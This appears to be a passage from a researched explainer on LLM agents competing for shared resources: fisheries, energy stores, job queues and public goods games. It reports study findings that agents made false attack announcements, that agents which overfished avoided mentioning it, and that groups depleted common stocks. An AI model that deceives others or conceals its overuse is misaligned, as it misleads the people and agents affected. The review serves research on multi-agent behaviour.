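# Competition among LLM agents and people for resources and performance, and the rules that protect shared goals

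## What is competition among LLM agents and people, and when does it harm the group?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more of it. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command, sending a message or booking an appointment, then checks the result and chooses its next action. The person it acts for is its user. Agents that serve different users increasingly compete with one another, and with people, for things that not everyone can have, such as a slot in a doctor's calendar or a share of a computing budget. Sometimes this competition works out well for everyone, and sometimes it leaves the competitors with less than if they had all held back.

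How an agent behaves when it competes depends on its model, but also in large part on its memory, tools, incentives and the behavior of others. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine what the action will be. In one simulation the paper describes, agents at first treated every gain by another agent as their own loss, but came to cooperate after enough interactions.

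Research on groups that mix people and agents is mostly about teamwork. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, survey systems in which one or more people supply information, feedback or control while one or more agents work. Collaboration, in which people and agents work toward a common goal, is by far the most common arrangement they find. In competition, participants pursue their own, often conflicting goals, and try to improve their personal performance or obtain resources "even if it negatively impacts collective results". In coopetition, participants share a task and also try to outdo one another at it, like two salespeople in the same shop.

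The words "even if" mean that this definition identifies competition by what the parties pursue, whether or not it does harm. Judging the harm requires a measure of the collective outcome, which is the result for the whole group rather than any one member's gain. Zou and colleagues add that competition must be kept within limits, and they name performance regulation and conflict resolution as ways to do this. Performance regulation means rules for measuring, judging and rewarding work so that individual success stays in line with the collective outcome. Conflict resolution means any procedure that ends a clash between parties whose aims cannot all be met.

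### Where the incentive to compete comes from

The simplest source of competition is a scarce resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests an ordinary case in which four researchers leave 92 jobs for their agents to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the fragments of text used to measure a model's output), but the shared budget is 100 million. Even if nobody in the lab dislikes anybody else, each job that one agent starts leaves fewer tokens for the others.

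A ranking or a prize creates rivalry even when nothing else is scarce. If a shop pays a bonus to the month's best seller, a salesperson can win it by selling more or by making sure that a colleague sells less. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two agents each managed a restaurant and competed for 50 customers. Each agent could see its rival's menu, customer count and reviews from the previous day. Each wanted the customers for itself, so the two agents did not share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains that two players who both want a prize that only one can win have mirror-image goals, while teammates who win or lose together have the same goal.

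Incompatible instructions can also put agents in conflict, even though there may be no quantity to divide. For example, one partner might ask an agent to keep Saturday free while the other asks a different agent to invite people for lunch that day. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three agents to move one shared program into a new programming language, but gave each agent a different language. More computing power would not have resolved the conflict, because the program could end up in only one of the languages.

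An incentive to compete leads to competition only if the agent acts on it. Sometimes the agent is explicitly instructed to maximise its own profit or get the highest score. Often no such instruction is necessary, because an agent that faithfully serves one user will promote that user's interests against everyone else's. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Training may also make an agent competitive. A system rewarded for beating opponents may keep competing in settings where nobody asked it to. Hammond and colleagues list competition during training, along with the human data that models learn from, among the pressures that can produce undesirable dispositions.

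When an agent takes the last appointment, an onlooker cannot tell from that act alone whether the cause was its prompt, loyalty to its user, or a trained disposition. Each cause has a different remedy. Anyone can rewrite a prompt. Loyalty is usually what the user wanted, so the fix has to come from the rules around the agents. A trained disposition is mostly for the developer to change.

### Social dilemmas

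A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so. The standard miniature is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time. To cooperate is to take the action that is best for the pair; to defect is to take the one that is best for oneself. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
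| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Promising beforehand to cooperate helps little unless something enforces the promise.

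Larger groups face the same problem in two common forms. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a token budget, is a limited stock that many can draw on, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. A public good is something people can use without leaving less for anyone else, and it is hard to shut anyone out of it. Clear documentation for a shared codebase comes close. The danger is that people take too much from a common-pool resource and contribute too little to a public good. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, identifies free-riding as the central problem in both, because people who can't be excluded from the benefits have a reason to enjoy what others contribute without contributing themselves. If everyone reasons that way, nobody produces the benefit.

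Giving in to the temptation to take more can leave every user with less over time. In a simple example, five users share a stock of 100 units. Each month they take what they want, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a ceiling of 100. If each takes 10, the remaining 50 doubles and the stock is full again. They can repeat this indefinitely, and each user gets 120 a year. If each takes 14, the remaining 30 grows to only 60. The next month they want 70 in total, but there are only 60, so each takes 12. The stock is then gone, and each user has received 26 in total.

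If one user takes 14 units while the other four keep to 10, the extra 4 units leave next month's stock 8 units short, at 92. An even share of that shortfall is 1.6 units, so the user gains 4 units and loses 1.6, while the other four together lose the remaining 6.4. The table shows what happens over time in each case, assuming the users keep to their rates and split the last of the stock in proportion to what they ask for.

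| Monthly take | Total after 3 months | Total after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 30 each | 120 each |
| One takes 14, four take 10 | 42 for the one, 30 for each of the four | 53.4 for the one, 38.1 for each of the four |
| One takes 10, four take 14 | 20.6 for the one, 28.8 for each of the four | no change |
| All five take 14 | 26 each | 26 each |

Over three months this is a true social dilemma, because each user gets more by taking 14 than by taking 10 whatever the other four do, but if all five take 14 they each get 26 instead of 30. Over twelve months, a lone heavy user is still ahead after five months, with 53.4 against 50, but then falls behind for good. If users must fix one of the two rates for the whole year, everyone taking 10 is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone taking 14 is also one, because a user who cuts back alone ends up with 20.6 instead of 26. The outcome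 therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the users look and whether they trust one another to keep taking 10. An agent whose assignment ends in March has little reason of its own to care about the stock in June. Researchers have since placed LLM agents in simulated fisheries with a similar structure.

### Useful rivalry and plain muddle

Two shops that sell the same kettle are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if they both keep the price high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If both cut their prices, they earn less and their customers pay less. The payoff table includes only the two shops, so it makes this good outcome look bad. Hammond and colleagues therefore place markets among the settings where people want agents to compete, and treat cooperation between rival sellers as a separate kind of failure, collusion.

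Competition can also improve the work itself. Tran and colleagues cite debates in which two agents argue opposite sides and a third judges them. Each debater tries to win, but the purpose is to reach a better answer. They also report that a single agent with a strong prompt can outperform a group whose competition is badly designed. Whether competition helps seems to depend on where the effort goes. A restaurant manager who improves the menu to win customers gives the town better food. Effort spent on spoiling a rival's work, or on looking better than the rival without being better, is over-competition and lowers the quality of the shared work.

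Groups also do badly when their members aren't competing. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents have the same objective but fail to fit their actions together, and conflict when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull to the left. In the same simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that drivers can block an ambulance even when they all want to let it through, but the researchers created the clash deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often this would happen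 on a real road.

One way to tell miscoordination from conflict is to ask whether communication alone would solve the problem. When agents want the same thing, one can announce its move and the rest can follow, because nobody gains by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement alone doesn't help, since the player who makes it still does better by defecting. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to ease as models get better at communicating, while conflict may get worse.

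Real cases often mix rivalry with other problems, so selfishness does not explain every shortfall in a group of agents. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests yielded 117 accepted jobs. The agents were rivals, since each was trying to get its own jobs through, but the flood of requests served none of them well. Anthropic attributes the flood largely to the agents being copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice at the same moment when they are in the same position. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks in which users' requests compete but leave room for compromise, and some of the losses they found came from agents that never acted.

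### Can the users govern themselves?

The calculation in which a user gains 4 and loses 1.6 resembles one in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). A herdsman on a pasture open to all gets the full value of each animal he adds, but he bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share it. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin concluded, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

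Ostrom, a political economist, accepted the logic but objected to how people applied it. The prisoners in the dilemma cannot change their situation because the district attorney has locked them up, but people who share a pasture or a fishery often can change theirs. Her example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where competition for the best spots among about 100 fishers had led to hostility and sometimes violence. Members of the local cooperative worked out a system in which the fishers drew lots each September for named sites and then all moved one site along each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisher who tried to take a good site out of turn would meet its rightful holder, who was sure to be there that day. The fishers settled the few breaches in the coffeehouse.

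Hardin's later wording is closer to Ostrom's view. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* he wrote that an "unmanaged" commons inevitably ends in ruin, which leaves open who does the managing. Ostrom did not think that users always succeed, and her cases include failures. Whether LLM agents succeed depends heavily on whoever builds their environment. Agents that cannot message one another, or see what the others take, are in the same position as the prisoners, even if they want to cooperate. They may also have too little time to work out rules. The fishers of Alanya needed more than ten years of trial and error, and their fish lasted that long, but a stock of 100 units is gone in the second month if each agent takes 14 units a month.

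## Do LLM agents overuse a shared resource?

LLM agents often overuse a shared resource in simulations. Most of the models that researchers tested in 2024 emptied a shared fishery within a few months, and several did so in the first month. Some models from 2025 and 2026 can keep a similar fishery going for a year when fish are plentiful, but groups of them still tend to deplete the stock when it grows back more slowly than they try to use it. The cause is hard to establish. The agents may be greedy, they may fail to foresee what happens next month, or they may be copies of one model that all make the same choice at once.

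### The GovSim fishery

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and they all fish at the same time. The agents then see what each of them caught and can discuss it freely. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good; otherwise the run lasts 12 months. These rules are nearly the same as in the 100-unit example above, so five agents that each take 10 tons a month end the year with 120 tons each.

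Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic with different stories. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water in a shared river. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging the agents to be cooperative or greedy.

Survival time is the number of months that the stock stays above the collapse level, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Over-use is measured against a threshold, the most the whole group can take without reducing next month's stock. If the stock is *h* and whatever remains doubles, the group can take *x* as long as 2(*h* − *x*) is at least *h*, so the threshold is half the stock. GovSim counts a catch as over-use only if a single agent takes more than this group threshold. This standard is very lenient,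 because an agent can take 50 tons from a full lake, five times its equal share of the threshold, and still not count as over-using it.

Even so, eight of the 13 models in the main 2024 comparison never kept a resource going for the full year. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a survival rate of 53.3%. Agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, took everything in the first month and got 20 tons each, a sixth of what they could have had by December.

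Piatti and colleagues found two changes that made a large difference. When they removed the discussion phase for the four models that had done best, over-use rose by 22%. When they added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone acted the same way, groups survived four months longer on average. The added sentence applies universalization, the idea in moral philosophy of judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are now mainly a baseline for later work.

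### Newer models on a harder lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight newer models on a version of the fishery in which agents can starve. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Rehm mainly studied agents that can pass laws, but also ran the game without laws. In the easiest version, the lake could replace 50 tons a month and the five agents needed only 35 in total. In 72.5% of these runs, at least one agent was still fishing in month 12.

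Results varied widely between models, although the figures for each model are rough because they come from only five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents going in every run. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, caught more than the lake could replace every month and lasted less than three months on average. Groups of Mistral Large 3 never overfished and always reached month 12, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left by then. The rest had dropped out because they didn't catch or save enough, although the lake could have fed them all.

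Rehm also tested lakes whose capacity shrank during the year. In the milder case, the total supply was just enough for five agents if they caught extra early on and saved it. Only 20% of these runs reached month 12 with anyone still fishing, and only 5% did so without an agent starving. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had been faultless when fish were plentiful, failed every time, and each run ended after eight months. Its total catch was almost exactly what five agents would get by taking 7 tons each for eight months. These agents seem to have simply taken what they needed all along, without managing the lake, and this happened to be sustainable until the lake shrank.

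### Draining a reserve they will need later

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of scarcity more cleanly, because it changes only how fast a shared energy store regrows and keeps the agents and their needs the same. It simulates four prosumers, which both produce and consume electricity. All four are copies of one model. Each has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it is 2.75 kWh short even if it saves its whole surplus. It can cover the shortfall by drawing from the shared store, cutting its own demand or buying from the utility grid. It can also give part of its daytime surplus to the store.

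The agents cannot talk to one another or see what the others take. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasts, and a warning that heavy use can reduce the store's future capacity for the whole group. The prompt doesn't include a request to cooperate or to preserve the store. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know its length.

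The store refills somewhat like a fish population. Each round adds *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the energy in the store, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the regrowth rate. The refill is zero when the store is empty or full and peaks at *rK*/4 when it is half full. The store starts with 30 of a possible 60 kWh, and the four agents together are 11 kWh short each night. The researchers changed only *r*, to set the peak refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round.

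All three model families in the study (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept the store healthy when the peak refill was 11 or more and ran it down when the peak was 10 or less. At 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs on the low reasoning setting. To hold the store at half full, each agent would have had to give up only about half a kWh of the 10 kWh it used each night. Instead, the groups' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the peak refill, about what they would have asked for if nobody had cut back.

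To find out whether the depletion was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two paths. On the social-planner path, a single planner chooses one policy for all four agents and counts everyone's service, now and later. On the open-access path, each agent considers only its own service and responds as well as it can to the others, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. Both calculations need a discount factor, which sets how much later service counts. Service ten rounds from now counts about 60% as much as service today with a factor of 0.95, and about 35% as much with a factor of 0.90.

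At 0.95, the store stays at or above half full on both paths, including the one on which everyone is selfish. At 0.90, the planner still preserves the store, but the selfish agents drain it. Under the worst scarcity, their average shortfall below the half-full level is 58%, almost the same as the Grok agents' shortfall. The GPT and Gemini groups had smaller shortfalls, at 39% and 46%.

The paper calls this overuse self-defeating because the agents that drained the store needed it later. Of the energy they had to buy from the grid, they bought at least 93% in the second half of the run. They therefore failed even by the selfish standard set in their prompt. The comparison has some weaknesses, since the calculated paths assume an endless future and fixed habits of use, but most groups began to overdraw so early that the end of the run can hardly explain it.

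### Greed, short sight or identical reasoning?

A greedy agent can lead a group to exhaust a shared resource. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

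Greed explains much less of the over-use when the prompt doesn't tell agents to be greedy. In Rehm's runs, at most 1.08% of catches counted as individual over-use by GovSim's lenient standard. The groups still took too much in 21% of months when fish were plentiful and in more than half of months when they were scarce, because five moderate catches were enough to exceed the limit. The standard doesn't count an agent that takes 15 tons from a full lake, even though that is more than its share, so these figures rule out only the most extreme individual over-use. The energy study is stronger evidence, because it shows that self-interested agents with enough patience would have preserved the store.

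This makes short-sightedness a more plausible explanation. Piatti and colleagues gave their models separate reasoning problems, including some in which a model had to choose a catch on its own. The models' scores on these choices accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived, and even the best model chose a sustainable catch only about 30% of the time. But this is a correlation across a small number of models, and it may reflect general ability, since a model that is good at one kind of problem tends to be good at others. The universalization experiment also supports this explanation, but it is ambiguous because the added sentence gave the threshold as a number. The agents therefore no longer had to calculate the threshold, in addition to being reminded of the future.

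In the energy study, a higher reasoning setting cut the Gemini groups' average shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference to the other two model families, so short-sightedness may not be the only cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but that bad planning, a poor understanding of how the store refills and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

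Looking ahead can make overuse worse when agents predict what their rivals will do. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, without letting the agents talk to each other. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the resource lasted 26.5% of the year on average. They then tried three methods in which each agent first predicts what the others will do. Averaged over the three scenarios, the resource lasted between 16.4% and 46.5% of the year, depending on the method. Prediction sometimes helped, and the best method in the fishery made the fish last 80.7% of the year, but one of the three methods did worse than ordinary reasoning in every scenario. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Depositors in a bank run have a similar reason to withdraw first, even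 if they bear each other no ill will.

Identical reasoning is a separate problem, clearest where the resource comes in slots. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, described above, the system accepted only about one job for every 20,000 requests. Thirty people would probably spread out their requests, since some would check every few minutes and others would come back after lunch. Copies of one model that see the same full queue tend to try the same thing, and when it fails they tend to make the same next attempt, such as sending requests more often. This can happen without any agent intending to shut the others out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their separate branches of a shared codebase the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

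Identical copies of an agent can avoid one another only up to a mathematical limit. Suppose two agents must pick different items out of eight, and both choose at random with the same probabilities. The chance that they pick the same item is the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which can't be lower than 1/8. To clear all eight items in four steps, they have to avoid a clash with eight items left, then six, four and two. Their best possible odds are 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Yuan and colleagues found that a trivial difference between the agents was enough to overcome this limit. They gave both agents a prompt for working out a division of labour and let them take up to ten steps. With identical descriptions and no randomness, the pair succeeded in 0.7% of trials. When the researchers labelled one agent Leader and the other Follower, the pair succeeded in every trial.

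In a fishery, by contrast, agents can all make the same choice without harm if that choice is sustainable. Here, five agents could safely take half of a 100-ton stock, or 10 tons each. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out from the situation how the resource should be divided and then take its own share. The resource lasted 85.2% of the year, still without any discussion. When agents skipped the step of checking whether others had a claim on the same stock, it lasted only 58.1% of the year. They then tended to divide up the whole lake instead of the safe half, and if all five take 20 tons in the same month, no fish are left.

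These explanations are mostly compatible. For a resource that regrows, the best-supported explanation is that agents give too little weight to the next month and copy one another, which spreads one agent's error to all of them. For a queue, the agents' similarity alone can cause most of the harm. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Anthropic describes no comparable run with a mix of models, and agents that differed from one another might also have learned to ask more and more often.

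### Do agents lie about what is left?

Agents could also exhaust a resource by misleading one another about it. The closest experiment is a game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026). Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and wear down a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. In most runs, agents could announce whom they planned to attack next. These announcements were false 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did.

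Those announcements concerned attacks, so the game doesn't show whether agents would lie about a shared stock. The misleading information about the biosphere came from the researchers, who let the agents believe that green industry could restore the biosphere when it could only slow the decline. The 44% figure probably also overstates the lying, because the researchers counted an announcement as a lie whenever the agent's next move didn't match it. An agent that saw its neighbour's army grow might have changed its mind. Most of the mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on someone other than the named target. In at most 2% of announcements, the agent promised peace and then attacked.

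Unreliable announcements still seemed to be better than none. The biosphere ran out in 7% of runs with them, compared with 40% without, though attacks rose slightly and more individual agents were eliminated. In a game that began with plenty of biosphere, agents preserved 57% of it when they were told accurately how much was left, compared with 73% without this information. According to the paper's abstract, the information reduced depletion, but the detailed results don't support that. Each condition had five runs, so the safest reading is that knowing how much of a resource is left doesn't necessarily make agents careful with it.

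Agents in GovSim have little to lie about, since everyone sees every catch. Piatti and colleagues noticed that agents that had taken too much usually avoided talking about it.

### From simulated lakes to real budgets

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists some real resources that agents could exhaust in this way, including a shared credit for paid software services, the water in a reservoir and the capacity of a transmission line. They resemble the simulated lake to different degrees. Water left in a reservoir is still there next month. Leaving a transmission line idle tonight doesn't let it carry more tomorrow, so it is more like the job queue. A prepaid credit doesn't grow back until somebody tops it up. The research lab with 100 million tokens to use overnight gains nothing by leaving half of them unused, and has to decide which jobs should get them. Results about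 patience therefore apply much better to the reservoir than to the token budget.

The simulated groups are also unusually uniform. GovSim and the energy study both fill each group with copies of one model. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, notes that GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to harvest, whereas in an office the manager's agent may well be able to take what it likes. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. This should make simultaneous rushes less common, although many agents facing the same situation may still behave more alike than people would. Variety also adds a risk, because an agent that holds back may be sharing with others that don't. *Risks and Controls* warns that these others will quickly take what it leaves, and concludes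 that limits have to come from shared rules.

The survival rates are a poor guide to any real system. In GovSim the fishery and the polluted river follow the same equations, yet the agents that Yuan and colleagues tested with ordinary reasoning made the fishery last 46.5% of the year and the river only 11.7%. If changing the story can make a fourfold difference, the percentages shouldn't be expected to hold for a company's computing cluster. Comparisons within one simulation are more trustworthy, because the researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether the agents can talk or how fast the resource refills. A company can run the same kind of test on its own cluster by giving a group of agents a small shared quota and recording how much is left after each round.

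## Do more capable models compete less destructively?

More capable models do not reliably compete less destructively. Models that reason at length before they answer often give less to a group than simpler models, yet some of the strongest models cooperate the most. The company that trained a model seems to matter more than the model's capability, and the goal in the prompt also makes a large difference.

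It would have been reasonable to expect more capable models to compete either less or more destructively. An agent that plans well should see that taking all the fish from a lake in January leaves none to catch in February. In the energy study described above, more reasoning did make one model family deplete the shared store much less. But an agent that plans well should also see when restraint will never benefit it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a selfish agent that calculates more accurately will defect more often. Better reasoning could therefore help a group in a long game but hurt it in a short one.

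### Models that reason often give less

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested both expectations with a public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a group project. The contributions double and are split equally among all four players. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, but a player who keeps its points while the other three contribute ends with 250. If nobody contributes, each ends with 100.

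OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away, but in only 33% when the researchers made it write out 15 reasoning steps first. In the prompt, the researchers told the model the rules and that everything else was uncertain. They didn't tell it to earn as much as it could, but in one trial its last reasoning step was to protect its self-interest.

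Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers. The table gives the number of contributions in 100 trials.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on: 93 |

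OpenAI trained its two models separately, so they differ in more than reasoning, and the same may be true of the Google and DeepSeek pairs. The experiment on GPT-4o alone is therefore better evidence that reasoning itself lowers giving. The Claude result shows that the drop can be small.

When the game ran for ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall. The GPT-4o agents also contributed less as the rounds went by. The game was a hard test of the idea that more capable models compete less destructively, because the researchers did not tell the agents in advance that it would repeat, so an o1 agent had little reason to build goodwill with its partners at the start.

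### What happens when users copy the best-paid agents

The mixed groups create a second dilemma, for the users. Each user would rather have the o1 agent, but they would all earn more if they all used GPT-4o. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the outcomes of such choices in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

They asked six models to describe either "collective" or "exploitative" strategies for three social dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds, without defining those words. They then had the descriptions turned into short programs that decide whether to cooperate based on the history of play. The programs run without further calls to a model, so hundreds can play at once. A developer can also inspect the programs before anyone uses them, but they can't talk to one another.

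The simulation begins with 512 users spread evenly over the models and the two attitudes. After each set of games, the 64 highest-earning users keep their agents. Everyone else copies another user's choice of model and attitude, with higher earners more likely to be copied. About one copy in ten then changes at random. An exploitative agent earns more than the cooperators in its own group, so users switch to exploitative agents. Fewer agents are then left to contribute, and everyone's earnings fall.

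In groups of 64, exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 became the most common choice in all 100 runs of the public goods game. The population ended up with 12% of what it could have gained by cooperating. Contributing is especially unattractive in a large group because a contributor gets back only about 3% of each point in a group of 64, compared with half in a group of four.

Collective strategies did win in one setting: when groups of four shared a resource that could run out, they prevailed in all 100 runs, and the population captured 73% of the possible gain. Willis and colleagues point out that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. Such groups earned far more than the others, so users copied their strategies.

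Newer models seem to follow instructions more fully than older ones, whether the prompt asks for exploitative or collective strategies. With mostly exploitative strategies in the shared-resource game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini earned close to the minimum, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. Mistral's groups avoided the worst results partly because it wrote nearly the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt asked for. When all users asked for collective strategies, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model to get the best possible result in this game at every group size. The results don't show a simple effect of reasoning either, since DeepSeek R1's groups did well in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation.

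### Clever agents at a crowded charger

When a resource comes in slots, as in Anthropic's job queue, the main danger is too many agents requesting slots at once. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to request one of a limited number of slots. If there are enough slots for all the requests, each agent that requested one gains a point and each agent that didn't loses a point. If there are too many requests, the system overloads, and those that requested slots lose a point while the others gain one.

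In the simplest version, with *C* slots and *N* agents, each agent makes a request with probability *C*/*N*, so that average demand equals capacity. Johnson then separately varied whether the agents run on different models, whether each learns from its own results, whether they form groups, and the number of slots.

The models are versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. Each predicts the next demand figure from a list of recent ones, without reasoning about its rivals. Software outside the model turns this prediction into *f*, the chance that the next round's demand will fit. The agent then makes a request with probability *df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*), where *d* is its disposition. An agent with *d* = 1 follows the forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite. Agents learn through small random changes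 to *d*, and those with similar dispositions tend to form groups.

When slots were scarce, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads. Using different models and letting agents learn made overloads more common, though forming groups reduced this effect. When slots were plentiful, the sophisticated agents caused almost no overloads, fewer than the coin-flippers did, and forming groups made overloads slightly more common. Johnson found that the advantage switched at about one slot for every two agents, in groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents.

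With seven electric cars, the grouped agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one car in neither. In the simplest case, one bloc requests a charger while the other holds back, so three or four cars request one in each round. That always overloads two chargers and never overloads five. The coin-flipping cars would overload two chargers in 32% of rounds and five chargers in 36%. The blocs therefore do worse than coin-flipping with two chargers and better with five. The turning point comes when there are just enough chargers for three or four requests, which is about half the number of cars.

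However, the agents in this comparison differ in more than how clever they are. Whoever sets the coin's odds knows how many slots and agents there are, while Johnson's other agents know neither. The odds are also set to fill every charger on average, while the blocs always leave at least one of the five idle. If the coin-flipping cars requested a charger only half the time, they would match the blocs' average demand and overload five chargers in 6% of rounds.

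Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from frequent overload. With a single slot, grouped agents that followed the forecast won 84% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 92% of rounds. But an agent wins an overloaded round only by holding back, so in most of these wins the agent correctly stayed away and did not get to use the slot.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models. When four agents shared two slots, large models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Coin-flipping would have overloaded it in 31%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents see the same short history, find the same pattern in it and act together. If each pair of agents has a correlation of only 0.2 in its choices,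 the variance of total demand among four agents is 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6 times what it would be if they chose independently.

The size comparison is weak evidence because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality alone had a larger effect than size. When three large-model agents competed for one slot, a group of optimists overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while a group of cautious agents did so in 25%.

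The agents' goal matters too. Mori and Johnson told each agent to maximise its own total payoff, whereas the coin suits a planner who wants demand to match capacity. If four selfish players all request one of the two slots with the same probability, the Nash equilibrium is to request one about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models roughly matched this prediction, and only the large models did clearly worse.

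The paper's three "tribes" are types that the researchers found by sorting the agents' behavior afterwards. The agents could not talk to or identify one another. Almost half of them requested a slot in about 85% of rounds and seldom got one. About a quarter requested one in just over half of rounds and usually succeeded. The rest asked so rarely that they went an average of 73.5 rounds in a row without a slot.

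### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all these games, an agent can gain something by being selfish. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that incentive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task requires four pieces. An agent can ask others for the pieces it lacks, and a public directory shows who has them. The sender loses nothing by sharing a piece and keeps its own copy. The agent that completes a task gets the revenue, but every agent has instructions in its prompt to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

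An agent earns the same from its own tasks whether or not it sends what a colleague needs, so this is not a social dilemma. Even a purely selfish agent would have no direct reason to refuse, and one that follows its instructions has a clear reason to help. An agent might still withhold something to bargain with, but that would put its own tasks ahead of the group's, against the instructions.

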